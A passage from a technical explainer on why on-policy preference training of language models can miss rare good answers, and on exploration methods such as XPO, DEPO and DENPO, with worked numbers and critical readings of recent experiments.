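
Drift can also be useful if the user's first choice was a local optimum. Suppose a user has seen only behaviours 0 to 4, selects behaviour 2 and rejects the others. Behaviour 10 is 8 steps from the selected behaviour and 6 from the nearest rejected one, so its drift is 0.57. With a weight of 2, the penalty lowers its score from 10 to −1.4, while behaviour 2 keeps its score of 3. The method would still keep behaviour 10 if its cell were otherwise empty, because Hagg and colleagues think it is better to show designers an alternative than nothing. They also suggest showing users how far each solution has drifted from their selection. A user who saw behaviour 10 could change their mind, and the computer would have to remove the old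 penalty before continuing.

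## Language models that supply their own comparisons

A quality-diversity archive keeps weak but unusual solutions because they may lead to better ones. Developers who train language models on preferences usually keep no such archive. The model being trained generates the candidates, so the evaluator can choose only among answers that the model currently produces.

### One round of online preference training

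For a given prompt, a language model's policy is a probability distribution over answers, with π(y) the probability of producing answer y. Each round of training samples two answers to the same prompt from the current policy; researchers call this on-policy sampling. An evaluator, often a reward model, picks the better one. Training then makes the winner more probable relative to the loser, and the next round samples from the updated policy. In practice, developers collect thousands of comparisons before each update.

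Training also charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before preference training. As Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, the aim is to find the policy with the highest value of:

average of v(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and β sets the price of moving away. The best policy under this rule has a simple form:

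π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(v(y)/β)

When β is 1, this matches the earlier result for an error-prone evaluator who judges candidates from a fixed source. When β is 0.1, being better by 1 multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000, so the best policy may favour answers that the reference policy almost never gives.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns this formula round. It treats β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) as the policy's own estimate of an answer's value. For a winner y⁺ and a loser y⁻, it minimises:

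loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−z)))

z = β × [log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻))]

DPO measures how much more probable the winner has become since training began, subtracts the same measure for the loser, and multiplies the result by β. The logistic formula converts this into a predicted chance that the winner wins, and the loss is low when that chance is high. The loss starts at 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss falls only to 0.63. If the two answers are identical, z is zero for every policy and the comparison has no effect.

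### Probability in place of distance

When a language model supplies both answers, its own randomness determines how different they are, whereas in the earlier examples someone chose the perturbation size. Developers can raise the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely words more often, but this produces more mistakes as well as more unexpectedly good answers.

Suppose the eleven behaviours of the earlier landscape are eleven answers to a prompt. The policy gives answer 2 almost every time and answer 10 once in 100,000 times. It can move from answer 2 to answer 10 without passing through the valley between them, because answer 10 wins 99.9% of the time when the two are compared, and training then makes it more probable. But answer 10 takes about 50,000 comparisons on average to appear.

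How unlikely the model is to write an answer therefore serves as that answer's distance from the model's current behaviour. Two answers with almost the same wording are far apart if the model never writes one of them. Answers that depend on several unusual choices in a row are especially far away, as in the long chain of positions.

Strictly speaking, a policy that has missed answer 10 in this way is not at a local optimum, because making that answer slightly more probable would immediately raise the average value. But the evaluator cannot steer training towards answer 10 without seeing it, and further comparisons of answer 2 with itself provide no information.

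### A lower bound that grows exponentially

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, calculate how long this can last. They study iterative Nash preference optimisation (INPO), a standard method that uses win rates instead of a single scale of value, so it can handle circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The goal is a policy that no other policy can beat after both are penalised for their distance from the reference policy.

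Nan and colleagues construct a problem on which INPO makes no progress for a long time. Let n be the number of comparisons per round, T the number of rounds and p a small probability. If

4n(T + 1) ≤ p × exp(1/(4β))

then, with probability at least 1 − p, the policy stays at least a constant distance from the optimum throughout. For p = 0.1, this covers about 6,700 comparisons in total at β = 0.02, and about 1.8 billion at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1 the limit is less than one comparison, so the bound is uninformative.

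The constructed problem has one prompt and three possible answers. Answer a always beats b, b always beats c, and a and c tie. The starting model nearly always gives b. It gives a and c with probability exp(−1/(4β)) each, which is about 1 in 270,000 at β = 0.02. Until a or c turns up, the evaluator only compares b with itself, and the policy doesn't change. Each round draws 2n answers, so the chance that any of them is a or c is at most 4n × exp(−1/(4β)). Summing this over all rounds gives the bound.

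The best policy at β = 0.02, found by solving the equations, gives answer a about 79% of the time and beats the starting model in about 80% of comparisons, so the missed improvement is large. An evaluator would recognise answer a as better the first time it appeared.

This is a worst case in which Nan and colleagues made the good answers rarer for smaller β. They could do this because a weak penalty allows the best policy to be further from the reference policy. A smaller β does not make a given model produce a given answer less often. Raising β in a real training run would only bring the optimum closer to what the model already does, without helping the model find a rare answer.

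The three answers in the constructed problem also have nothing in common, whereas a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to give a better kind of answer to one question can make that kind more likely on another. In the same paper's experiments, INPO trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with a reward model as the evaluator. At the default β of 0.0025, the bound for the constructed problem would exceed 10⁴¹ comparisons. But the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers with a language model as judge, rose from 35% to 54%. Evidently it could improve a great deal by using answers that were less rare.

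With a weaker penalty and much larger steps, INPO's win rate fell to 30%, below the untrained model's. Steps that are too large can destabilise training, so this drop doesn't show that the model failed to explore.

### Samples that improve with the policy

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) reach a much more favourable result for on-policy DPO without added exploration. The result depends on coverage, or how likely the sampled data are to include the good behaviours that training should find.

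A list of features describes each answer. The coverage number C is the variance of these features among the best policy's answers divided by their variance among the sampled answers, in the direction where this ratio is largest. If C is 50, the sampled answers have only a fiftieth of the best policy's variance in some direction that matters, so they contain little information about it.

After a batch of n comparisons, the squared error of the new policy is roughly proportional to C/n. A policy with a smaller error is closer to the best one, and its answers have better coverage, so the next batch is more informative even if it is no larger.

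Kim and colleagues' crude upper limit on C is exp(2r) for a policy with error r. For example, suppose the batch is large enough that, under this limit, each round changes the error from r to 0.1 × exp(r). A starting error of 3 then falls to 2.0, 0.75, 0.21 and 0.12 over four rounds. With a quarter as many comparisons per batch, the factor 0.1 becomes 0.2, and the limit on the error after the first round is 4.0. This is higher than the starting error, so the argument no longer guarantees progress. A learner that kept sampling from the starting model would need about 265 of the larger batches to match the error after the fourth round.

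An offline learner, which uses only comparisons of the starting model's answers, needs a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε² in the worst case to reach an error of ε. On-policy DPO needs only about the larger of C × log(R/ε) and R²/ε², where R limits how far the policy can move. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting more comparisons early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when the policy needs fine adjustment.

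| | Nan and colleagues' lower bound | Kim and colleagues' convergence result |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Any win rates, including cycles | One scale of value with the logistic link function |
| Answers | Three unrelated answers | Answers share features, so one verdict is informative about others |
| Number of comparisons | Too few for a good answer to appear | Each batch is large compared with C |
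| Result | Probably no progress | Error shrinks by a constant factor per round, down to a floor set by batch size |

The number of comparisons matters most. In the worst case C is exponentially large, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that online and offline methods both need about C comparisons before they can learn anything. The two results are therefore compatible, because the lower bound describes training before a good answer has appeared and the convergence result describes training once the batches contain enough information. Which result applies to a real model depends on how often the model already gives good answers.

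Kim and colleagues also assume that the evaluator follows the true preferences and that the model can represent the best policy. Their main theorem covers policies that depend on a fixed list of features. Such policies are simpler than neural networks that learn their own features.

### Why a fixed dataset needs wider coverage

Offline DPO requires global coverage, meaning the dataset must cover the answers of every policy that training might reach. Online methods with a KL penalty need only partial coverage, meaning the dataset must cover the best policy's answers. Raheja and Pochhi attribute this result to *The Importance of Online Data* (2024). They measure coverage by averaging π(y)/μ(y) over a policy's answers, where π(y) and μ(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the data source produce answer y. If a policy always gives an answer that the data source produces once in a thousand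 samples, the average is 1,000.

The DPO loss shows why answers outside the dataset are a problem. Suppose the dataset compares only answers A and B, and a third answer, C, is terrible. One policy gives A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%. Another gives A 1% of the time, B 0.1% and C 98.9%. A is ten times as probable as B in both, so the two policies have the same loss, and nothing in the data rules out the second one.

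With online training, a policy that had drifted toward C would soon produce it, and the evaluator would reject it. The KL penalty also helps if it is calculated from the policy's own answers. HyPO, a hybrid method, combines DPO on old comparisons with a KL penalty on fresh answers, so it needs no new human judgments.

Online sampling can take extremely long to find good answers that are still rare, although it quickly exposes bad ones that have become common. Raheja and Pochhi also credit online methods with finding valuable answers that the data did not cover at first, which is too strong as a general claim. Even partial coverage requires the data source to produce the best policy's answers reasonably often, and the three-answer problem fails this condition.

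### How the samples narrow

Preference training makes winners more probable, so the model's answers tend to become more alike. Researchers measure this with entropy:

H = −(sum of π(y) × log π(y) over all options)

Researchers usually calculate a language model's entropy for each token, the word or part of a word that the model chooses next. If two options are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 and two samples differ half the time. If their probabilities are 99% and 1%, the entropy is 0.06 and two samples differ only 2% of the time, so nearly all comparisons are between identical answers.

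The best measurements come from training with automatically checked rewards, where a program tests whether the answer is correct. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models without a KL penalty. During the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives the formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to performance R and entropy H:

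R = −a × exp(H) + b

Here a and b are constants for a particular experiment. The formula predicts that performance plateaus at b − a when entropy reaches zero.

The correlation alone doesn't show that low entropy causes the plateau, since a model that has learned the right answer should also have low entropy. Slowing the loss of entropy gives better evidence. *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of the software library verl, reports that Cui and colleagues' method for doing this improved average results by 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The early narrowing of the samples had therefore prevented some of the potential gain.

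The process reinforces itself. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, as rewarding successful choices left it with fewer alternatives to try. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that entropy falls mainly because of the tokens in better-than-average answers, and warns that the policy may settle at a local optimum too early. Low entropy also limits the size of later updates, according to *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), so a narrow policy changes slowly even when a better answer appears.

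A KL penalty slows the narrowing only if the reference policy stays fixed. Kim and colleagues point out that some methods replace the reference policy with the latest policy after every round, so the preference for high-value answers compounds. With β equal to 1, an advantage of 1 in value multiplies an answer's odds by 2.7 in the first round and by about 22,000 over ten rounds. Eventually the policy gives only the highest-value answer it can produce.

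### Groups of answers that all score alike

With checked rewards, developers often sample a group of answers to the same problem and score each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the usual formula for an answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training promotes or suppresses it:

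advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the scores

In practice the denominator includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates how often a group of eight contains no correct answer:

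| Chance that one answer is correct | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with no correct answer | 98.4% | 92.3% | 66.3% | 43.0% |

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time therefore takes 13 groups on average to produce a correct answer. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the same weights and can make the correct solution even rarer, so the model may lose it even though training never marked it as wrong.

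Zhou tested this explanation on mathematics problems by changing the training only where the risk was high. Training proceeded as usual on problems that the starting model solved at least once in eight attempts. On the rest, Zhou applied only a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model. This improved both the accuracy of single answers and the number of problems solved when the model had many attempts. The penalty has to start early, because it uses the policy's own samples and cannot restore a solution that no longer appears in them.

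Comparisons are less vulnerable to this problem. An evaluator can prefer the better of two wrong answers, as people did when they rewarded small signs of progress in Enduro. But the preference has to be large enough to affect training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy can learn extremely slowly from a reward model that ranks every pair correctly.

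The reason is low reward variance. Reward variance is half the average squared difference in reward between two answers drawn from the policy. If a reward model gives all the likely answers almost the same reward, the training objective is nearly flat around the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum time tenfold. As with the long chain, drawing more samples would not remove the limit.

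In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a less accurate reward model sometimes led to faster improvement because it separated the likely answers more clearly. The right reward model also depends on the policy, since different policies can produce different answers. Narrowing makes the problem worse because it reduces the variance in reward. If two answers differ in reward by 1, the variance is 0.25 when they are equally likely, but only about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. Razin and colleagues studied the usual procedure for training on human preferences, so this cause of a plateau is not limited to automatically checked tasks.

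### Behaviour that the starting model almost never produced

If training can reinforce only the answers a model samples, it may just make the model more consistent at what it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 92%. If the starting model catches up with the trained one when both get many attempts, training has mostly made existing solutions more frequent.

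*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) reports that Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025, and that starting models even overtook trained ones at several hundred attempts. Yang then compared 20 released models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. Under tight length limits, 82% of the change in accuracy came from whether the model finished its answer within the limit. With looser limits, the trained models mainly gave correct answers more reliably. Solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets, after subtracting cases where the reverse happened.

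Eight failures are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem, because a model with a success rate of up to 31% would still fail all eight attempts at least 5% of the time. Yang's measure therefore counts many solutions that the starting model could have found with a few more attempts, which makes the small total more striking. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, just 3.5% held up on closer checking. But all 20 models began as reasoning models that had already learned from other training, so they may have had less left to discover.

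Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked instead at individual token choices. Training had raised a model's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the untrained model write the answers, but whenever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, they used the trained model's choice. This affected only about 4% of tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4%. Using the untrained model's top choice at such points, after the same opening word, gave 14.7%. Training had therefore done more than make the model pick its existing top choices more consistently, although the untrained model may still have ranked the new choices second or third.

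The trained model had also lost variety. Among 16 answers, it used 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 before training. Given 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%. Most of the benefit of training came from a few decisions and did not require losing variety.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. After 256 attempts per problem, the trained model had solved 96.3% of the test problems and the starting model 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. Training clearly did more than make common answers slightly more common. However, the gap had narrowed from 13.0 points after 128 attempts to 10.6 after 256, partly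 because the trained model had few problems left to solve. A model with a success rate of up to about 1% could also fail 256 times in a row, so the starting model may have been able to solve some of the 33 problems very occasionally.

Outside help makes a larger difference. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 of five models by 0.5 points. They then ran three rounds in which a teacher model wrote solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what the model being trained could solve, followed by reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the starting models' average. As with the demonstrations for robots, a few outside solutions gave the policy something to improve that it rarely sampled on its own.

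These tests of reach all used automatically checked answers, so they don't settle how far human preferences can take a model. People can reward partial progress toward an answer that the model has never completed, which a check for correctness cannot do. But many requests have no single correct answer, so pass@k has no direct equivalent for them. A possible test is to have people choose the best of 256 answers from the starting model and compare it with a typical answer from the trained model. If they preferred the trained model's answer, preference training would have produced something that the starting model rarely or never did.

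## Deliberate exploration in preference training

A good answer that a model rarely writes might turn up among 256 samples, but asking people to read that many for every prompt would be very expensive. Deliberate exploration changes the training rule or the choice of comparisons so that the evaluator sees unfamiliar answers sooner. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, call ordinary sampling passive exploration, because new answers come only from the policy's own randomness. They write that it can trap policies around local optima.

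### Making familiar answers less probable

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, propose a method called XPO, which adds one term to DPO. In each round the current policy writes one answer and the reference policy writes the other. After the evaluator has chosen, training minimises:

DPO loss + α × (sum of log π(y′) over the reference policy's answers y′)

The logarithm falls as an answer becomes less probable, so the new term moves probability away from answers the reference policy typically gives. The weight α sets the strength of this effect.

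Suppose a policy gives answer A 98% of the time, and B and C 1% each. The evaluator has preferred A to B and has never seen C. As in the earlier example of offline DPO, halving the probabilities of A and B leaves their ratio and the loss unchanged but raises C to 50.5%. The evaluator will then probably see C soon, and if C loses, training on that comparison pushes its probability back down.

Xie and colleagues describe this as optimism in the face of uncertainty. Under the formula for the best policy, the reference policy's typical answers become rare only if much better answers exist. XPO makes the typical answers rarer, as if better ones did exist. If they do, the policy improves, and otherwise the evaluator's judgments correct the mistake.

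Under this guarantee, the number of comparisons needed depends on coverability, rather than growing exponentially with 1/β as it does with passive sampling. Coverability is the largest factor by which any policy under consideration makes any answer more probable than a single source of answers does, when that source is chosen to make the factor as small as possible. With two possible answers, a source that gives each half the time keeps this factor at 2 or less, however small β is. But if there are a million unrelated answers and a policy for each, coverability is a million. The guarantee is therefore most useful when a judgment of one answer also gives information about others.

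The bound on the number of comparisons still includes another exponential factor, exp(4R), where R is the range of values. This factor is about 55 when R is 1 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ when R is 10, as in the landscape of eleven behaviours. Large differences in value are a problem because verdicts hardly distinguish between answers that all win almost every time. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) aims to remove this factor with POPO, a method that bases the bonus on the probability of winning instead of on value.

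Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a preference model as the evaluator. XPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for DPO without the extra term. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts, XPO scored 27.2% and DPO 24.9%. They warn that a different random seed can change these win rates by three or four points, so the gains are weak evidence that the extra term helps. A model trained by comparing the best and worst of eight answers scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1% on Arena-Hard, using four times as many generated answers.

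### A bonus that can cancel itself out

Several exploration methods start from the more general rule of training a reward model both to fit the comparisons and to make the best achievable policy look as valuable as possible. This is meant to inflate the estimated reward of uncertain answers so that the policy tries them.

Li and colleagues prove that, with the usual KL penalty, this rule has no effect on the policy. Comparisons determine only the differences between answers' scores, so training can increase the bonus by raising every score by the same amount, which doesn't change the policy. XPO avoids the problem because the term it actually uses lowers the probability of particular answers. Li and colleagues generalise such terms and apply them only to rejected answers, so that preferred ones don't lose probability.

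A repeat of the comparison with XPO again used a reward model as the evaluator. On a Llama 3 model, DPO won 73.1% of comparisons with the starting model, XPO won 72.4%, and the three versions of the new method won between 74.3% and 75.0%. On a Mistral model, DPO won 78.4%, XPO won 79.7%, and the new versions won between 79.7% and 81.0%. The new versions produced more answers that the reference model rarely gives, but the share of distinct four-word sequences in the sampled text, a common measure of variety, rose from 84.2% to at most 84.5%.

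### Rewarding poorly covered comparisons

XPO treats all of the reference policy's answers alike, even if the evaluator has already judged many similar ones. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep a record of what past comparisons have covered. Their method, DEPO, represents each answer by 512 numbers derived from the language model's internal activity. Let ψ be the difference between the numbers for two answers, and let the matrix V accumulate these differences over all past comparisons. The bonus for a new pair is:

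b = γ × √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

For example, suppose V starts as the identity matrix and every ψ has length 1. If a pair differs in a direction no past comparison has covered, its bonus b is γ. After 99 comparisons in that direction, the bonus falls to γ/10. DEPO adds b to the estimated difference in value before applying the logistic formula, so it is optimistic about unfamiliar pairs.

With d features and T comparisons, the total regret grows at most as d√T, so halving the average regret takes four times as many comparisons. This result assumes that value is a weighted sum of known features, and the bound still contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the weights. Zhang and colleagues also bound the same part of the regret by √(dT/g), where g measures how varied the comparisons are. They say this bound can be tighter, but apart from logarithms it doesn't improve on d√T, because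 they assume that ψ is never longer than 1. That assumption keeps g at or below 1/d, and at g = 1/d the second bound equals d√T.

The trained version also differs from the theory. In the full definition, a policy can earn a larger bonus by writing answers in poorly covered directions. To save computation, the trained version calculates b only for pairs already collected. The policy can't change b for those pairs, so b only affects how strongly each pair influences training.

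After three rounds from the same starting model that Xie and colleagues used, DEPO nevertheless won 41.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 36.1% for DPO, 38.2% for XPO and 40.1% for POPO. A reward model again served as the evaluator. DEPO's comparisons were also somewhat more varied. The ten directions with the most variation accounted for 59% of the total variation, compared with 69% for DPO.

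### Searching for an opponent that exposes weaknesses

Looking for answers of high value makes less sense if preferences run in circles, as in rock, paper, scissors. A policy that has compared only rock and paper will settle on paper, and discovers its weakness only when it meets scissors. Nan and colleagues therefore search for opponents. Their method, ENPO, trains a second policy, the explorer, whose answers the evaluator compares with the learner's. In simplified form, the explorer maximises:

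(disagreement on the explorer's answers)² / (λ + squared disagreement on past comparisons)

Disagreement here means how much the learner and an alternative policy differ on how probable different answers should be. The constant λ prevents division by zero. The ratio is large when the two policies agree on everything compared so far but differ sharply on the explorer's answers, so those answers are worth comparing next. Unlike XPO, which does nearly the opposite, ENPO also makes the learner's own recent answers more probable, which keeps the updates stable while the opponent changes.

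The guarantee has no exponential dependence on 1/β, even when preferences are circular. But the number of judgments per round grows as the cube of the round number. The hundredth round needs about a million judgments, and the first hundred rounds together need about 26 million.

Searching through all possible policies is impractical for a language model, so Nan and colleagues trained a simpler version called DENPO. Its explorer exaggerates the learner's latest update. If the update doubled the odds of one answer against another, the explorer might quadruple them. This can speed up progress in a direction the policy has already found, but it doesn't help the policy find one. In the three-answer problem behind their lower bound, the explorer would have no useful update to exaggerate until a better answer happened to appear, so DENPO would take at least as long to find one as INPO, the standard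 method.

Nan and colleagues tested DENPO in the same three-round experiment as INPO. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three training runs. For both methods, the runs at the two largest step sizes also used a weaker KL penalty.

| Step size relative to the default | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | 53.7% | 52.1% | 46.3% | 30.2% |
| DENPO | 52.0% | 52.6% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

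XPO scored 47.1%. DENPO was slightly worse than INPO at the default step size and clearly better only at step sizes that destabilised INPO. The stabilising term may therefore explain much of the gain, and this comparison doesn't separate its effect from the explorer's. The reward model used as the judge scores each answer, so its preferences could not be cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A), and the experiment didn't test the method on the kind of preferences it was designed for.

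DENPO needed fewer pairwise judgments than INPO. With the largest steps, it reached 56.2% after two rounds and 320,000 judgments, while INPO reached 53.7% after 600,000. However, each DENPO round took about twice as much processor time.

### Choosing the most informative pair

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) let the policy write its answers as usual but choose more carefully which ones to compare. For each prompt the policy writes 16 answers, which form 120 pairs. A hundred small networks, all attached to one reward model, predict the winner of each pair. The evaluator sees the pair on which their predictions vary most.

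If half the networks give the first answer a 90% chance of winning and half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16, and a verdict would show which half is right. If they all predict 50%, the variance is zero and a verdict would be mostly noise, since every network rates the answers as equally good. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The method rated "positive" and "Neutral" as the most informative pair, and "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least.

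With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model matched the result of offline training on 200,000. At a minute per comparison, that would reduce the judging time from about 3,300 hours to 330. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but they get this figure by extending the fitted curves well beyond the data.

A reward model simulated these choices in place of people. It was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and it also determined the win rates in the final test. The result therefore shows that the method learns this model's preferences efficiently. People may be less consistent, and their preferences may be harder to predict from a small number of choices.

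The choice of pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The new method also updated the policy after every 64 prompts, whereas the offline baseline collected all its comparisons from the starting model. Asghari and colleagues observed that the performance of earlier online methods rose and then fell sharply. The new method prevented this collapse by adding a small positive constant to each answer's training signal, which is ordinarily the answer's predicted chance of winning minus one half. A run that deteriorates after a good start may therefore need a different update rule rather than more exploration.

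Sampling 16 answers per prompt instead of two also makes rare answers appear sooner. An answer that the policy gives once in 100,000 samples would appear about once in 6,250 prompts instead of once in 50,000. But an answer a million times rarer would still take a million times as long to appear, because all the candidates come from the current policy.

### Fewer judgments but just as many samples

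Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguish the number of judgments an algorithm needs from the number of answers it has to generate. Exploration can greatly reduce the number of judgments. But an algorithm that can obtain answers only by sampling from the model needs, in the worst case, at least roughly as many samples as the starting model would take to produce a nearly optimal answer by chance, or exp(R/β) if that is smaller.

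Finding an answer that appears once in 100,000 samples can therefore require about 100,000 samples, even if the evaluator judges only a small fraction of them. Judging so few is still a valuable saving, because generating a sample costs much less than having a person judge it. A human demonstration avoids this limit because it doesn't come from the model.

XPO seems to avoid this limit, but its guarantee covers only the number of comparisons needed, and assumes that each update finds the policy with the lowest possible loss. The exploration term makes the loss non-convex, so the loss can have local optima of its own, and there is no known efficient way to minimise it in general. Foster and colleagues show that no method that only modifies training and explores with ordinary policies can always be efficient in both judgments and computation, even if the starting model has good coverage. Their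 alternative, SpannerSampling, narrows the search by drawing extra samples from the starting model while generating answers.

### Did any policy escape a local optimum?

None of these experiments first established that ordinary training was stuck. Most ran each method for three rounds and compared the results, so a better score could mean faster progress toward the same plateau. In the DEPO experiment, for example, plain DPO was still improving in the last round. Its win rate on a set of general prompts rose from 87.1% to 91.2%.

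Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run for six rounds, which took about as much processor time as three rounds of DENPO. INPO peaked at 54.0% and ended at 45.6%, while DENPO reached 57.9%, so more training alone did not close the gap. The problem was more likely instability or a growing mismatch between the reward model and the test than a local optimum, because a policy at a local optimum would not get worse with further training.

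The most relevant test of rare answers is a mathematics experiment by Li and colleagues. They removed every problem that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved in two attempts, which left about 12,000 of 17,000 problems. They used an automatic checker to grade answers, and trained on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. On three separate test sets, models trained with DPO solved an average of 56.9% of problems within 16 attempts, and those trained with an added exploration bonus solved 61.9% to 62.8%.

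This gain is larger than in the chat experiments, which suggests that exploration matters more when good answers are uncommon. But a model that solves a problem half the time still fails twice in a row in a quarter of cases, so many of the remaining problems may not have been very hard for it. Every training pair also required a correct answer, so the bonus could not help with a problem until a correct answer was available. Preference training can reduce variety, and the comparison didn't include the untrained model, so the bonus may have preserved solutions that DPO lost instead of finding new ones.

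DEPO's results on programming problems are also ambiguous. The evaluator favoured whichever of two programs passed more tests, so it could reward partial progress. A 7-billion-parameter coding model solved 3.8% of medium problems before training, 14.5% after DPO and 18.8% after DEPO. On hard problems, the figures were 6.9%, 8.7% and 9.7%. DPO therefore achieved most of the improvement without deliberate exploration.

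A direct test would continue ordinary training until quality levelled off, then add exploration while keeping the same evaluator. The experimenters would also need to continue the ordinary training without exploration for comparison, in case it was still improving slowly. If quality rose again with exploration, they could sample the earlier policy many times to see how rarely it had produced the better answers.

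### Strange answers and misplaced confidence

Most unfamiliar answers are not better than familiar ones, so exploration uses some of the evaluator's time on poor answers. On AlpacaEval 2, XPO and DENPO both trailed their baselines after the first round but finished ahead. In DEPO, doubling the weight of the exploration bonus lowered the final win rate on general prompts from 92.8% to 89.6%, which was worse than the 90.2% from cutting the weight to a tenth.

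Zhang and colleagues suggest that exploration also explains a temporary second-round drop on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. That seems unlikely, because plain DPO, which had no exploration bonus, dropped further than DEPO.

Because models made all the judgments, these experiments don't show how people would respond to a stream of strange answers. Two very different answers may be easier to compare than two near-copies. But if both are long and wrong in different ways, people could find the comparison tiring and might choose almost at random. Developers who collect comparisons from their product's users would also have to show them more bad answers.

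Choosing comparisons also depends on knowing where the reward model is uncertain. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that groups of reward models tend to underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data, because they all make the same mistake there. If every model in a group has learned to overrate answers formatted as lists, their predictions agree and the variance is low. The method therefore does not select comparisons involving lists, although human judgments of them would be particularly useful.

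*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that in 2022 Gleave and Irving found that selecting comparisons by disagreement between reward models was no better than choosing them at random. The estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward model's actual errors. They attributed this partly to the models being too similar, since all of them came from the same language model. Ensembles whose members differ from the start of training do better, but their members still share some failures.

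The hundred networks used by Asghari and colleagues share nearly all of their reward model, so they could all make the same mistakes. Each includes a fixed random component meant to keep its predictions different from the others', and the method worked well in simulation. But random differences don't guarantee that the networks will disagree where they are wrong. Also showing the evaluator some randomly chosen pairs could reveal mistakes the networks share.
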